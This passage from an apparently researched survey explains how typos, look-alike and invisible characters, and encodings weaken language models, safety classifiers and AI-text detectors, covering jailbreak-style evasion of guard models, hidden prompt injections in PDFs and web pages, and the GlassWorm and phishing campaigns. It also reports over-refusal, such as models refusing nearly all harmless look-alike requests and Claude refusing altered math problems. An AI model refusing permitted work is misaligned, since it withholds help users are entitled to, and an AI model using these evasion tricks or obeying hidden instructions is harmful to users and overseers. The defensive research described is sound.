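Tao and colleagues treat token-edit distance as only part of the explanation. When they compared edits with the same token-edit distance, removing words shifted a model's representation of the sentence about three times as far as changing characters did. A misspelled word still has most of its letters, but when a word is deleted, the model has only the context to work with.

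If a researcher feeds "lowest" to the toy model as six single letters and the end mark, the token-edit distance is seven, more than for "lowist", although every letter is correct. Zheng and colleagues found that real models often cope with such input, but that performance tended to decline as the pieces became smaller. A change with a small token-edit distance can also cause errors. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of 14 models got it wrong. Both words are single tokens, so the change replaced one familiar token with another without splitting the word into pieces.

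Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied how models handle text split into single characters. They found that a model's layers can rebuild the usual tokens, so that the activations at a word's letters come to resemble the embedding of the whole word. This rebuilding depends on attention, the operation that passes information between positions in the text. When the researchers blocked attention among the letters of each word in the early layers, the models recovered fewer words and answered fewer questions correctly. Removing the rebuilt words from the activations also hurt accuracy, but only in the early layers, because the model had already used the words by the later ones.

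This repair works much better in some models than in others. On four multiple-choice tests, Gemma-2-9B lost 4 to 8 percentage points when it received text as single characters, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 31 to 36. Gemma's early layers recovered most of the words. Llama's recovered only about a quarter, and most of the rest appeared too late to help. Qwen2.5-7B fits this pattern less well, because it lost only 2 to 9 points even though Yang and colleagues could detect just over half of the words anywhere in its layers.

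The ability develops during training, even when developers always split the text into tokens the standard way. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) compared OLMo-2-7B's activations, at different stages of training, for ordinary prompts and for the same prompts split differently or containing typos. As training went on, both changes shifted the activations less, except in the last layer, but some difference always remained. Typos are presumably harder to handle, since the letters the model has to assemble no longer spell the right word.

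### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

Most comparisons between tokenizers can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Llama and Qwen, for example, split text differently, but they also have different designs and training data, so any of these could explain a difference in performance. Altıntaş and colleagues avoided this problem by training 14 language models of about a billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenizers, which were taken from existing models. The models had the same design, mixture of training text and training schedule, and a token that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same vector in each model.

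Every model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but longer tokens hold more text, so the amount of text inevitably differed between tokenizers. The model with ByT5's tokenizer trained on 100 gigabytes of text, and the one with XGLM's trained on 477. The researchers therefore retrained four of the models on identical text and found much the same pattern of weaknesses.

The benchmark starts from easy questions, such as naming the capital of France, which most of the models answered correctly. Native speakers then altered the questions in English, Italian, Turkish, Farsi and Chinese, imitating mistakes that people and software make. The score is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses, so a model that starts at 95% accuracy and scores 0.15 falls to about 81%.

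The average drop under noise (typos, keyboard slips, scanning errors and misplaced or missing spaces) was 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the difference to fragmentation, which they consider especially damaging in languages with complex word forms. In Turkish, "gün sayısı" means "number of days". If the space moves one letter to the right, giving "güns ayısı", mBERT's tokenizer produces "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı" instead of "gün" and "sayısı".

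The gap between languages is less clear in the detailed results. The loss from keyboard slips was 0.18 in both English and Italian, 0.19 in Chinese, 0.24 in Turkish and 0.26 in Farsi. Chinese written in Latin letters without spaces had by far the largest loss, 0.53. The models had rarely seen Chinese in that form, and switching to Latin letters caused a loss of 0.60 even with spaces. The test without spaces therefore raises the average non-English loss for reasons that have little to do with typos.

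The drop under noise varied by tokenizer, ranging in English from 0.10 for TokenMonster to 0.19 for Aya. TokenMonster's vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes entirely from English text, yet its model also had the smallest average drop over the whole benchmark. The researchers suspect that it benefits from splitting a given word more consistently than other tokenizers do, for example with and without a space in front. But its model was also the least accurate of the 14 on unaltered questions, so its accuracy had less room to fall. ByT5's drops were 0.14 in English and 0.18 in other languages, so reading bytes gave it only a slight advantage on English noise.

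Noise is an exception to Altıntaş and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of tokenizer affects robustness more than model size does, though that conclusion may hold for the benchmark as a whole. They trained models of three sizes with Llama-3.2's tokenizer, and the drop under English noise shrank from 0.20 at 300 million parameters to 0.15 at 1 billion and 0.09 at 7 billion. That range is as wide as the one between the best and worst tokenizers. In a group of 20 existing models, most of them larger or trained for much longer, the average drop was 0.06 in English and 0.16 in the other languages. More training and larger models seem to make up for much of the damage from typos in English, but less of it in other languages.

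### Typos in harder tasks

A model can name a capital without relying much on the question's exact wording, but harder tasks leave less room for error. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in a tenth of the words in four sets of reasoning questions. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard slips and to 56.9% when neighbouring letters were swapped. Adding filler such as "um" and "you know" lowered accuracy only to 84.0%.

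Zhu and colleagues blame fragmentation, but their most direct test of this is weak. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 problems with keyboard slips, and the same problems with harmless extra words that added as many tokens. It solved 64.2% of the problems with keyboard slips and 66.2% of those with extra words, a gap that could easily be chance. Swapped letters fragmented the text just as much as keyboard slips, yet the model solved 68.2% of the problems with swapped letters, almost as many as the 69.4% it solved without errors. A statistical analysis of 4,160 examples supports their explanation better. The more a typo fragmented the text, the more likely a correct answer was to become wrong, even after allowing for the number of added tokens. Numbers played a large part in the failures on mathematics, and a typo in a number can change the problem itself.

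The evidence on stronger models is mixed. With keyboard slips, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With its reasoning mode on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 kinds of alteration to competition mathematics problems and found leading commercial models largely unaffected, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered problems. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Strong models can perhaps work out and undo these alterations because, unlike random typos, they follow fixed rules.

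### Accidents and deliberate changes

Tao and colleagues damaged text at random, and Altıntaş and colleagues imitated ordinary mistakes. Neither study tested deliberate attacks or safety classifiers. A random typo may fall on an unimportant word or in a place where the model can easily repair it, but an attacker can look for the changes that do the most harm.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six small language models and found that deliberately chosen token replacements disrupted every model more than random replacements in the same positions. Both kinds of replacement changed the same number of tokens, so token-edit distance could not distinguish them. A guard model that loses only a few points to random typos may therefore fail badly on a few well-chosen ones.

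## Why do refusals and safety classifiers weaken on unusual spelling or encoding?

A model may understand an oddly spelled request but respond differently than it would to the same request in ordinary spelling. The usual explanation is that general training teaches the model to interpret many forms of text, including typos, slang and simple codes. Safety training, the later stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, covers fewer of these forms, and a small guard model covers fewer still. If all of this holds, the model can understand a request that its guard model fails to recognise.

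Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt named the gap between general and safety training "mismatched generalization" in 2023. It is hard to test for because a chatbot that gives no useful answer to an encoded request may have refused it or may have been unable to decode it.

### Understanding a text and refusing it

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, separated the two by asking models only to decode text. A decoded text is either right or wrong, so a model's accuracy on harmless text shows how well it reads the code. If its accuracy is lower on harmful text in the same code, safety training is a likely reason. The measure is a subtraction:

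Δ = P(harmless) − P(harmful)

Here P is the share of texts that the model decodes exactly. The researchers calculated Δ separately for harmful instructions and the opening lines of harmful replies. They wanted Δ to be low for instructions, because decoding a request is not the same as carrying it out, and high for replies, because a model that decodes a harmful reply has written harmful text.

They tested five models from 2024 on nine codes and ciphers, and based the safety analysis on the four simplest, which include Morse code. For each code they used 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful instructions and 100 harmful replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71% of the harmless texts, 46% of the instructions and 51% of the replies. GPT-4o decoded 48%, 42% and 47%, so it decoded harmful text almost as often as harmless text. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded only about 1% of all the texts. Its Δ was also close to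 zero, but this isn't evidence about its safety training, because it couldn't read the codes.

The comparison is imperfect because the harmless texts varied more in length and style than the harmful ones, which could make them easier or harder to decode. The averages also include one code that none of the five models could read. Still, the GPT-4o results support the first two steps of the chain: the model could read several of these codes, and its safety training made little difference to what it decoded.

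Maskey and colleagues then added six safeguards to GPT-4o, one at a time. The table gives the share of texts that the model still decoded exactly.

| Safeguard | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Filter for improbable text, on the input | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Splitting the input into smaller tokens | 32% | 23% | 48% |
| Llama Guard, on the input | 48% | 41% | 48% |
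| Reminder to answer responsibly | 48% | 41% | 48% |
| GPT-4o checks its own reply | 48% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama Guard, on the output | 49% | 5% | 12% |

None of the three input safeguards could distinguish harmful text from harmless text. The filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, blocked both kinds at about the same rate. Using smaller tokens made harmless text harder to decode but had no effect on harmful replies. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, had almost no effect.

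Yet when Llama Guard checked GPT-4o's output instead, the share of harmful replies that got through fell from 47% to 12%, and harmless texts were unaffected. The guard was the same in both positions, but in the second, GPT-4o had already decoded the text into plain English. This is good evidence for the last step of the chain, since the guard recognised the material in one form but missed it in another that GPT-4o could read.

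Both checks that worked also blocked nearly all the harmful instructions. Maskey and colleagues count this as over-refusal, because the user had asked only to have the text decoded. A company with a stricter policy might accept this.

### Refusals that no longer track harm

So far this suggests that unusual text makes models refuse less. In some models it makes them refuse nearly everything. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, and sent them to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sent each request in ordinary spelling and again with look-alike characters. These were the refusal rates:

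| Model | Harmful, ordinary | Harmless, ordinary | Harmful, look-alikes | Harmless, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

With look-alike characters, Llama refused 99% of both harmful and harmless requests, so its refusals no longer depended on what the request was. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap. Llama's fell from 82 percentage points to zero, while Qwen's fell only from 81 to 61. Refusal rates on harmful requests alone would not show this, because by that measure all four models cope well with look-alike characters, and Mistral copes better with them than with ordinary spelling.

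In tests, all four models could still decode between 88% and 98% of the look-alike text. A second kind of altered lettering did lower refusals of harmful requests in some of the models, so the outcome depends on both the model and the alteration.

Some of the weakening came from the test prompts rather than the altered characters. Tests of this kind usually put the altered text in a template that describes it as encoded. When Zhang and colleagues used the same template with unaltered requests, Llama refused 83% of the harmless ones, so the template alone removed most of its harm gap. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the altered characters caused the loss. A study that compares plain requests with encoded ones without this control can easily attribute the effect of the template's instruction to the tokenizer.

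Tülu 3's developers published the model after each of three training stages, which made it possible to test the second step in the chain. Between the first stage and the last, the harm gap grew from 55 to 80 points in ordinary spelling and from 20 to 46 with look-alike characters. Training thus improved the model's judgement of unusual text about as much as its judgement of ordinary text, and the difference between the two gaps stayed at about 35 points.

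Some of what the model learned clearly carried over to look-alike text, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the explanation, that safety training stops working on unfamiliar text. The model started from a lower level on look-alike text, and the later stages didn't close the gap. Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' activations, but withdrew that analysis after finding that their probe had learned to recognise individual test items.

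Few researchers measure how often models refuse harmless text altered in the same way as harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on altered requests and two benchmarks of over-refusal, and found no such measurement. Wei and colleagues included a harmless control in 2023, but it was a single prompt, and later papers dropped it.

### Baszta, a small classifier for Polish

Some monitors in use are much smaller than Llama Guard, and one of them has detailed results on altered spelling. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a Polish safety classifier they built at the company Billennium. It has 124 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the smallest Qwen3Guard, and checks text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm.

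Baszta's developers trained HerBERT, a general model of Polish, further on 26,248 labelled texts, far fewer than Qwen3Guard's developers used. Most of the texts came from existing collections, such as social media posts and material on cyberbullying, and most were statements. Only about 9% were harmful requests to a model, which are what a chatbot's monitor has to catch. During training, Baszta's developers also altered some texts at random by removing Polish accents, replacing letters with digits or look-alike characters, and adding typos.

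What Baszta recognises depends heavily on this collection. Just under 5% of it was synthetic, written partly to imitate the style of requests to a chatbot. When Górski and colleagues trained one version of Baszta without the synthetic texts, its F1 score, averaged over the five categories, fell from 63.3 to 47.2 on a separate set of 520 harmful requests. The spelling was unchanged, but this version had been trained on fewer texts phrased like chatbot requests.

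Baszta also seems to rely a good deal on vocabulary. With settings suitable for real use, it scored 49.6 on the same requests, while a simple statistical model that only counts words and short strings of letters scored 46.2. A classifier that relies largely on familiar words has little information to use when unusual spelling or encoding turns those words into unfamiliar tokens.

To find specific weaknesses, the developers tested Baszta on HateCheck-PL, a set of 3,815 short test cases grouped by the kind of language they contain. Baszta recognised 54% of the hateful cases overall and 41% of those with spaces inserted into words. It did worse on two groups with no disguised spelling, recognising 37% of cases that imply hate without stating it and 30% of those that consist only of a slur. Unusual spelling is therefore one of Baszta's weaknesses but probably not the largest. Górski and colleagues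 later attribute the remaining failures to disguised spelling, but their own figures don't support this.

### What happens when a program restores the spelling

Górski and colleagues next altered the 520 requests in six ways. They ran the classifier on each altered version before and after a program tried to restore the spelling. The program replaces look-alike characters with the usual ones, removes inserted spaces, shortens repeated letters and turns digits back into letters, but it does not restore missing accents. The table gives F1 and the share of the classifier's decisions that differed from those on the unaltered text.

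| Alteration | F1, altered | Decisions changed | F1, restored | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 47.7 | 5.5% | 49.6 | 0% |
| Digits for letters | 41.5 | 7.1% | 47.1 | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 40.9 | 10.0% | 48.5 | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 29.6 | 14.6% | 47.6 | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 48.6 | 2.6% | 48.6 | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 34.3 | 12.4% | 42.6 | 7.8% |
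| Average | 40.5 | 8.7% | 47.3 | 3.0% |

The alterations lowered Baszta's score by 9 points on average, and restoring the ordinary spelling recovered about three quarters of that loss. The classifier was the same throughout and had already learned to recognise many of these requests in ordinary spelling, so most of the loss came from spelling differences it had not learned to handle.

The recovery doesn't show which property of the altered text caused the problem. Restoring a word brings back its usual tokens, but it also replaces a rare spelling with a common one, and either change could explain the improvement. Other researchers have used attribution analysis, which estimates how much each token contributes to a model's output, to link character-level jailbreaks to safety-relevant words losing influence once the tokenizer fragments them. Baszta's results are compatible with that account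 but don't test it.

The results offer some support for the importance of training data. Baszta's training data included look-alike characters, digits in place of letters and missing accents, and these alterations lowered its performance by 1 to 8 points. The other three alterations lowered it by 9 to 20 points. However, severity may explain part of this pattern, since removing an accent changes a word much less than a heavy combination does.

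The experiment has other limits. The developers wrote the restoration program to undo their own changes, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle other alterations. Because all 520 requests are harmful, the experiment can't show whether restoration causes false alarms. The share of changed decisions is a more reliable measure than the average F1, because vulgarity makes up a fifth of that average and only four requests count as vulgar. Nobody gave the altered requests to a chatbot, so Baszta provides evidence about what a small monitor misses, but not about whether a larger model would have understood the same text.

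A guard model trained on altered text can still be less accurate on it than on ordinary text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard with 0.6 billion parameters whose training included altered spellings. On ordinary text, it missed 4.1% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5.3% of harmless ones. On altered versions of the same requests, those rates rose to 12.3% and 13.9%. Because both rates more than doubled, the guard had become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just flagging more or fewer requests overall.

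The general model from which the developers built this guard missed 93% of harmful requests in a test made up mostly of altered text. It also missed 87% on another test set, so it had probably never learned to act as a guard, and the 93% figure is weak evidence that odd spelling caused the misses.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) takes the same approach as Baszta's restoration program, but for encoded text. In a test, a program decoded 100 encoded harmful requests, and the filter then flagged all of them. As with Llama Guard on GPT-4o's output, a fairly simple monitor did well once another system had interpreted the input. This only works for encodings the program can decode.

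### Detectors of AI-written text

Safety training can't explain every failure on altered text, because some of the monitors that fail play no part in refusals. Many detectors of AI-written text, for example, measure how predictable a text is. Language models tend to choose likely words, so on average another language model can predict their writing more easily than a person's.

*DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 12 detectors on 3.46 million texts in eight languages, including English, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. People wrote some of the texts, and four commercial models wrote or revised the rest. In one test, the researchers altered 15% of the words in the AI-written texts by repeating, deleting or replacing characters or by inserting invisible ones.

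The simplest detector, which uses only the average log-probability of the tokens, had an F1 score of 66.9 on unaltered text and 26.8 on altered text. Binoculars, a more elaborate detector that compares the predictions of two models, fell from 75.9 to 45.6. The scores of two classifiers trained on labelled examples barely changed. One, built on the multilingual model mDeBERTa, fell from 99.96 to 98.3.

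Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse in detection to look-alike characters splitting whole words into fragments that almost never follow one another. The average log-probability per token was −2.24 for human text and −1.83 for unaltered AI text, or typical token probabilities of about 11% and 16%. The simplest detector labels a text AI-written if its average is above roughly −2.0. Replacing some characters with look-alikes lowered the average for AI text to −5.71, or about 0.3% per token, so the detector labeled it human-written.

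But −5.71 is also far from typical of human writing, at about eight standard deviations below the human average. This was a clear sign that something was wrong with the text, and the detector missed it because its rule checks only whether a text is too predictable.

The two trained classifiers may have learned to treat odd characters as evidence of AI writing. Wu and colleagues altered only AI-written texts, so a classifier that did this would have scored well even if it could not recognize the altered words. Paraphrasing, which leaves no odd characters, reduced the mDeBERTa classifier's score to 73.4, so a detector that resists changes in spelling can still depend on wording.

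Language mattered less than the kind of alteration. Across all the paraphrases and character changes, the average scores of four representative detectors ranged from 41.1 in Russian to 46.8 in Chinese. Results varied more between alterations in Chinese and Arabic than in European languages. When trained on one language and tested on another, the detectors that measure predictability lost about 17% on Arabic, Russian and Chinese, while the mDeBERTa classifier stayed above 95.

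### Stronger models and suspicious spelling

Much of this evidence comes from small or two-year-old models, and there are signs that the gap has narrowed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five open models complied with only 1.3% of disguised harmful requests on average, before any extra protection. This low rate may partly reflect a failure to understand the requests. The models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and without a decoding test like the one Maskey and colleagues used, it is hard to tell whether a model refused a request or failed to read it.

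The strongest models are less likely to fail because they can't understand the text. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) concludes that recent safety training appears to have largely closed the gap for fixed, well-known encodings. The chain would predict this once developers include those encodings in safety training. It would also predict continued weakness on forms they leave out, and *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) finds that frontier models' refusals still depend too much on surface form when only the style of writing changes.

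Making the main model better at reading unusual spellings and encodings doesn't help a separate monitor that reads the input itself. If anything, it widens the gap between them, because the model can then understand inputs that the monitor still can't. A monitor that checks the model's output is less affected, as long as the model answers in plain language.

A monitor can also react to unusual text without understanding it. Llama refused 99% of requests written in look-alike characters, which might be acceptable to a company that cares only about missed harm. Few people write to a chatbot this way, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse all such requests. But blanket refusal also blocks people whose text is odd for innocent reasons, such as the café owner from earlier whose Russian keyboard produced the wrong "a".

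## What happens when people, filters and models see different text on the same page?

A person, a filter and a model can each receive a different text from the same document. The person sees the rendered page, which a browser or word processor draws on the screen, while a keyword filter searches the stored characters. A model usually gets text that a program called an extractor has copied from the file without most of the formatting. Extractors sometimes include text that the page doesn't display, or leave out text that it does.

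| | Person looking at the page | Filter matching strings | Model given extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Sees nothing | Receives them, so a word that contains one no longer matches | Receives them, usually as unfamiliar tokens |
| Look-alike characters | Usually sees the familiar letter | Receives a different code point and finds no match | Receives unfamiliar tokens but can often work out the word |
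| Text hidden by page styling | Sees nothing | Finds it if it searches the stored text | Often receives it as ordinary text |

These typical cases have exceptions. Look-alike characters vary in how closely they match the originals. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of watermarks made from such characters, found that only about 15% of the substitutes for English characters matched the originals pixel for pixel, and most of those replaced the space. A model may also ignore the invisible characters it receives. In *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), five models followed instructions written in invisible characters at most 17% of the time unless they could also run programs.

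### Code that looked like blank space

GlassWorm is a criminal campaign that hid malicious code in invisible characters and spread it through software that developers share. Anyone who opened an affected file saw blank space where the code was, but the computer running the program read the characters like any others. In Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it*, Justin Cappos, who studies software supply chains at New York University, compares the trick to a typewriter that hides a second message in slight variations of ink colour.

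According to Makari's *Glassworm Is Back* (2026), the security company Aikido first found code hidden this way in March 2025. The campaign became widely known that October, when infected extensions for the code editor VS Code turned up on Open VSX, a public registry. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reported seven extensions with more than 10,700 downloads. Researchers at Koi Security discovered the attack through one extension's abnormal behavior, without having to spot anything in its code.

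Some early reports exaggerated the outbreak. The Eclipse Foundation, which operates the registry, said in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that the reported figure of 35,800 downloads was too high because it included downloads by bots. The malware stole developers' credentials, which the attackers could then use to reach more projects, but it was not a self-replicating worm. The Eclipse Foundation considered the incident contained by 21 October, but ten days later Aikido found that the attackers had shifted to GitHub, where developers store and review code.

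A much larger wave followed in March 2026. Makari found at least 151 affected repositories, or code projects, on GitHub, which the attackers appear to have altered between 3 and 9 March. The real number was higher, because many affected repositories had already disappeared. The hidden code came with plausible small changes, such as bug fixes and new version numbers. Makari concludes that developers can't rely on visual review to catch it.

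Reviewers could still see the short piece of code that the attackers needed to extract the hidden part, and Makari found the 151 repositories by searching for it. It is also unclear how many reviewers had a chance to object. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) reports that the attackers used stolen credentials to push malicious code straight into the main versions of more than 300 repositories. GlassWorm is therefore good evidence that people can't see code hidden this way, but not of how often a careful review would have failed.

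On 26 May 2026, CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation cut the operators off from the machines they had infected, but related malware kept appearing. On 2 October, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) reported two malicious VS Code themes linked to GlassWorm, with thousands of installs.

Cappos blames inadequate security tools rather than careless maintainers, and he seems to be right, at least about the hidden characters. Blank space looks the same whether or not it contains code, so reviewers need software that displays code points to see the difference.

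### Email that people could read normally

In September 2026, Microsoft researchers described a phishing campaign that put invisible characters inside financial words such as "funding" in fraudulent offers of business loans. Recipients could read the words normally, but a filter searching for "funding" would find no match, and a classifier that reads tokens might receive unfamiliar fragments. The report is titled *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026). "ASCII smuggling" is a security term for hiding text in invisible characters, but in the messages the researchers examined, the characters carried no hidden text and only broke up words.

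Microsoft found the campaign by accident while searching for emails that contain hidden instructions to AI assistants. The first version of the search kept matching harmless messages with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emoji contain the invisible characters it looked for. After researchers excluded the emoji, the search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

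The volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February, almost stopped every weekend and dropped sharply after 15 May. About 96% of the flagged messages came from finance-themed senders that the researchers attributed to the campaign. The campaign began before the senders used these characters and continued after they dropped them, so the dates cover only the period of their use.

The trick probably achieved little against Microsoft's own filters. Over 99% of the messages triggered protections that didn't depend on detecting the characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation. Microsoft's software can also take a picture of a message and extract the visible text, which gives the filter roughly what the recipient sees. Microsoft reported these figures about its own product, and they don't show how well other companies' filters worked.

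Spammers have used invisible characters for years. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) reported a steady rise in two kinds. The 2026 campaign used a different kind, which is so rare in ordinary mail that Microsoft recommends treating it as a warning sign.

### Why prevention is hard

Many security teams use a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. In April 2026, MITRE added an entry on invisible characters, *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), which lists GlassWorm as its example. According to the entry, the technique "cannot be easily mitigated with preventive controls" because it abuses ordinary features of a system.

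Of the 40 languages in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, 22 ordinarily use at least one of the invisible characters that the study considered for its watermarks. Khmer, for instance, uses one to mark the breaks between words. Software that banned all such characters would therefore damage legitimate text. But MITRE's view is too pessimistic for keyword filters, which can normalize a copy of the text before searching it and leave the original unchanged.

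For detection, MITRE recommends looking for a combination of signs. A script that looks harmless but contains an unusual number of invisible characters is suspicious, especially if it then decodes hidden content and starts other programs or connects to the network. This approach worked when Koi Security discovered GlassWorm through its abnormal behaviour. However, the code has to run first, and CrowdStrike warns that detection usually comes after the harm is done.

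### A sixth algebra problem and a page about bins

Two small tests show what assistants do with text that their users can't see. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. In one version, the PDF's text layer (the machine-readable text stored in the file) contained a sixth problem: solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0.

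Howard asked Claude and OpenAI's Codex to prepare an answer sheet for each version. When the sixth problem was in the file, both assistants solved it, correctly giving 3 and 8. They also noted that it wasn't on the printed page, so a teacher who read the answer sheets would have learned of it. The file contained other hidden requests, including one for the assistant to identify itself, but neither assistant visibly complied with them. Perhaps the assistants solved the algebra problem because it seemed to belong in an algebra quiz. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the test can't show how often this happens.

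In the second test, Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, planted six instructions to AI assistants, five hidden and one visible, in a fake council web page about bin collections. The extractor dropped two of the hidden instructions. The other three reached the model as ordinary page text, along with the visible one. The page listed a subscription at £52, and one instruction was to say that it was free.

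Saxton asked his AI system about the bins in three ways. Each time it gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. This was only one page and one home-built system. Saxton doesn't rely on the model to recognize the next attempt, so his system also stops any agent that has read a web page from writing files, sending messages or running programs, even if nobody has noticed hidden text.

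### How extractors change Office documents

An extractor can mislead a model even when the file contains no instructions. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten extractors that AI applications commonly use on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Li put a unique marker string in each place where such a file might hold text, then checked which markers came out.

Li found 31 places where at least one extractor's output differed from what a reader sees by default, and every extractor differed somewhere. In 19 of these places, the extractor returned text that the reader can't see, and in the other 12 it dropped text that the reader can see. PowerPoint extractors mostly added text, such as speaker notes and hidden slides, while Word extractors mostly dropped text, including headers, footers and footnotes.

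Extractors can also change visible content. Accountants often format a spreadsheet to show amounts in thousands, so a cell that stores 1,000,000 may appear as $1,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored number. On a test slide with four text boxes, four of the five PowerPoint extractors returned the boxes in a different order than a person would read them.

The features that cause these differences are common in ordinary files. In a sample of 2,229 files from public collections, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations and footers in 56% of Word documents. Hidden text appeared in 7% of Word documents, and 7% of spreadsheets displayed a value that differed materially from the stored one. A monitor that flagged every such feature would have a very high false-positive rate.

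To check that extraction was responsible for wrong answers, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text and a neutral question about it. The text came from four pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair had the same visible content, but one was designed to extract badly and the other extracted correctly. Each model answered ten times per document. All 120 answers based on the bad extractions were wrong, and all 120 based on the good ones were right.

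One question was about the maximum safe pressure of a pump. The manual's footer listed it as 80 psi, but the extractor had dropped the footer, so the models answered that the manual didn't state a limit. In the spreadsheet test, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items. They matched because the extractor had returned the stored values for those too, so nothing in the model's input could reveal the mistake, however carefully it reasoned.

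Li also tried misleading documents on eight commercial products in October 2026. In 64% of 400 trials, the product gave the wrong reading without mentioning any discrepancy. Results varied widely even between products from the same company:

| Company | Chat assistant | Misled | Coding agent | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | 80% | Claude Code | 24% |
| Google | Gemini | 100% | Antigravity | 22% |

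Both coding agents often unpacked the files and inspected their parts, which probably explains most of the gap, though they also received more specific requests than the chat assistants did. Li used only a few files and designed them all to mislead, so the 64% is not an error rate for ordinary documents.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

A teacher can't distinguish Howard's two quizzes by looking at them. Conversely, *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) points out that a monitor that reads only extracted text can't tell whether an instruction was visible on the page or hidden. Such a monitor might wrongly flag Murray's own paper, which quotes many such instructions in visible text. Comparing the page with the extracted text can reveal the difference that each observer misses.

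PhantomLint makes this comparison automatically. It first looks for passages that resemble instructions to an AI, then makes an image of the part of the page where each passage should appear. It runs text recognition on the image and reports any suspicious words that are in the extracted text but not in the image. It found the hidden instructions in all 26 documents that Murray made for testing. Its false-positive rate was about 0.09% on 3,402 documents, including academic papers, theses and CVs. The real cases it found included CVs with hidden requests to recommend the candidate.

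By default, though, PhantomLint checks only passages that resemble a short list of typical instructions. It would probably miss Howard's sixth problem, which looks like ordinary algebra. It also searches only for extracted text that isn't visible on the page, so it wouldn't detect a footer that the extractor had dropped.

Li's own defence, Prism, covers more kinds of difference. It applies the rules of the Office file format to work out what a reader would see, and passes that text to the model. This takes about half a millisecond per document. The rules leave some things unsettled, such as the reading order of boxes on a slide. In those cases, Prism renders the document with two programs and compares the results, which takes about 12 seconds. Nearly all presentations need this slower step.

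The three models answered correctly in every trial when given Prism's text, including on 28 further documents designed to mislead them. When Li used Prism as a checker, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, several of which contained real differences. In a separate test, however, the format rules missed text that was technically displayed but too small to see, as did a variant of the slower step that reads a PDF's text layer. Prism's own slower step reads an image of the page instead, and Li hasn't yet evaluated it on such text.

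### What a person approves

Suppose an accountant opens the café's budget, sees a total of $1,000 and approves it. An AI agent then processes the same file, receives 1,000,000 and acts on that number, which the accountant never saw. Li considers the risk greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output.

The accountant could catch the error by comparing the agent's summary with the spreadsheet, since the two totals would differ. Omissions are harder to catch this way. A summary of the pump manual can be correct in every sentence and still leave out the pressure limit, and nothing in it would prompt a reviewer to look for one. The reviewer would have to start from the page and check that the summary includes everything important.

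Showing reviewers the extracted text would help, provided that their software also displays invisible characters. The text would have to come from the run under review, because coding agents choose their tools on each run and may read the same file differently. Automated monitors also need this text, because a guard model that uses a different extractor may approve text that the model it watches never received.

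## What do vision models lose between the pixels and the answer?

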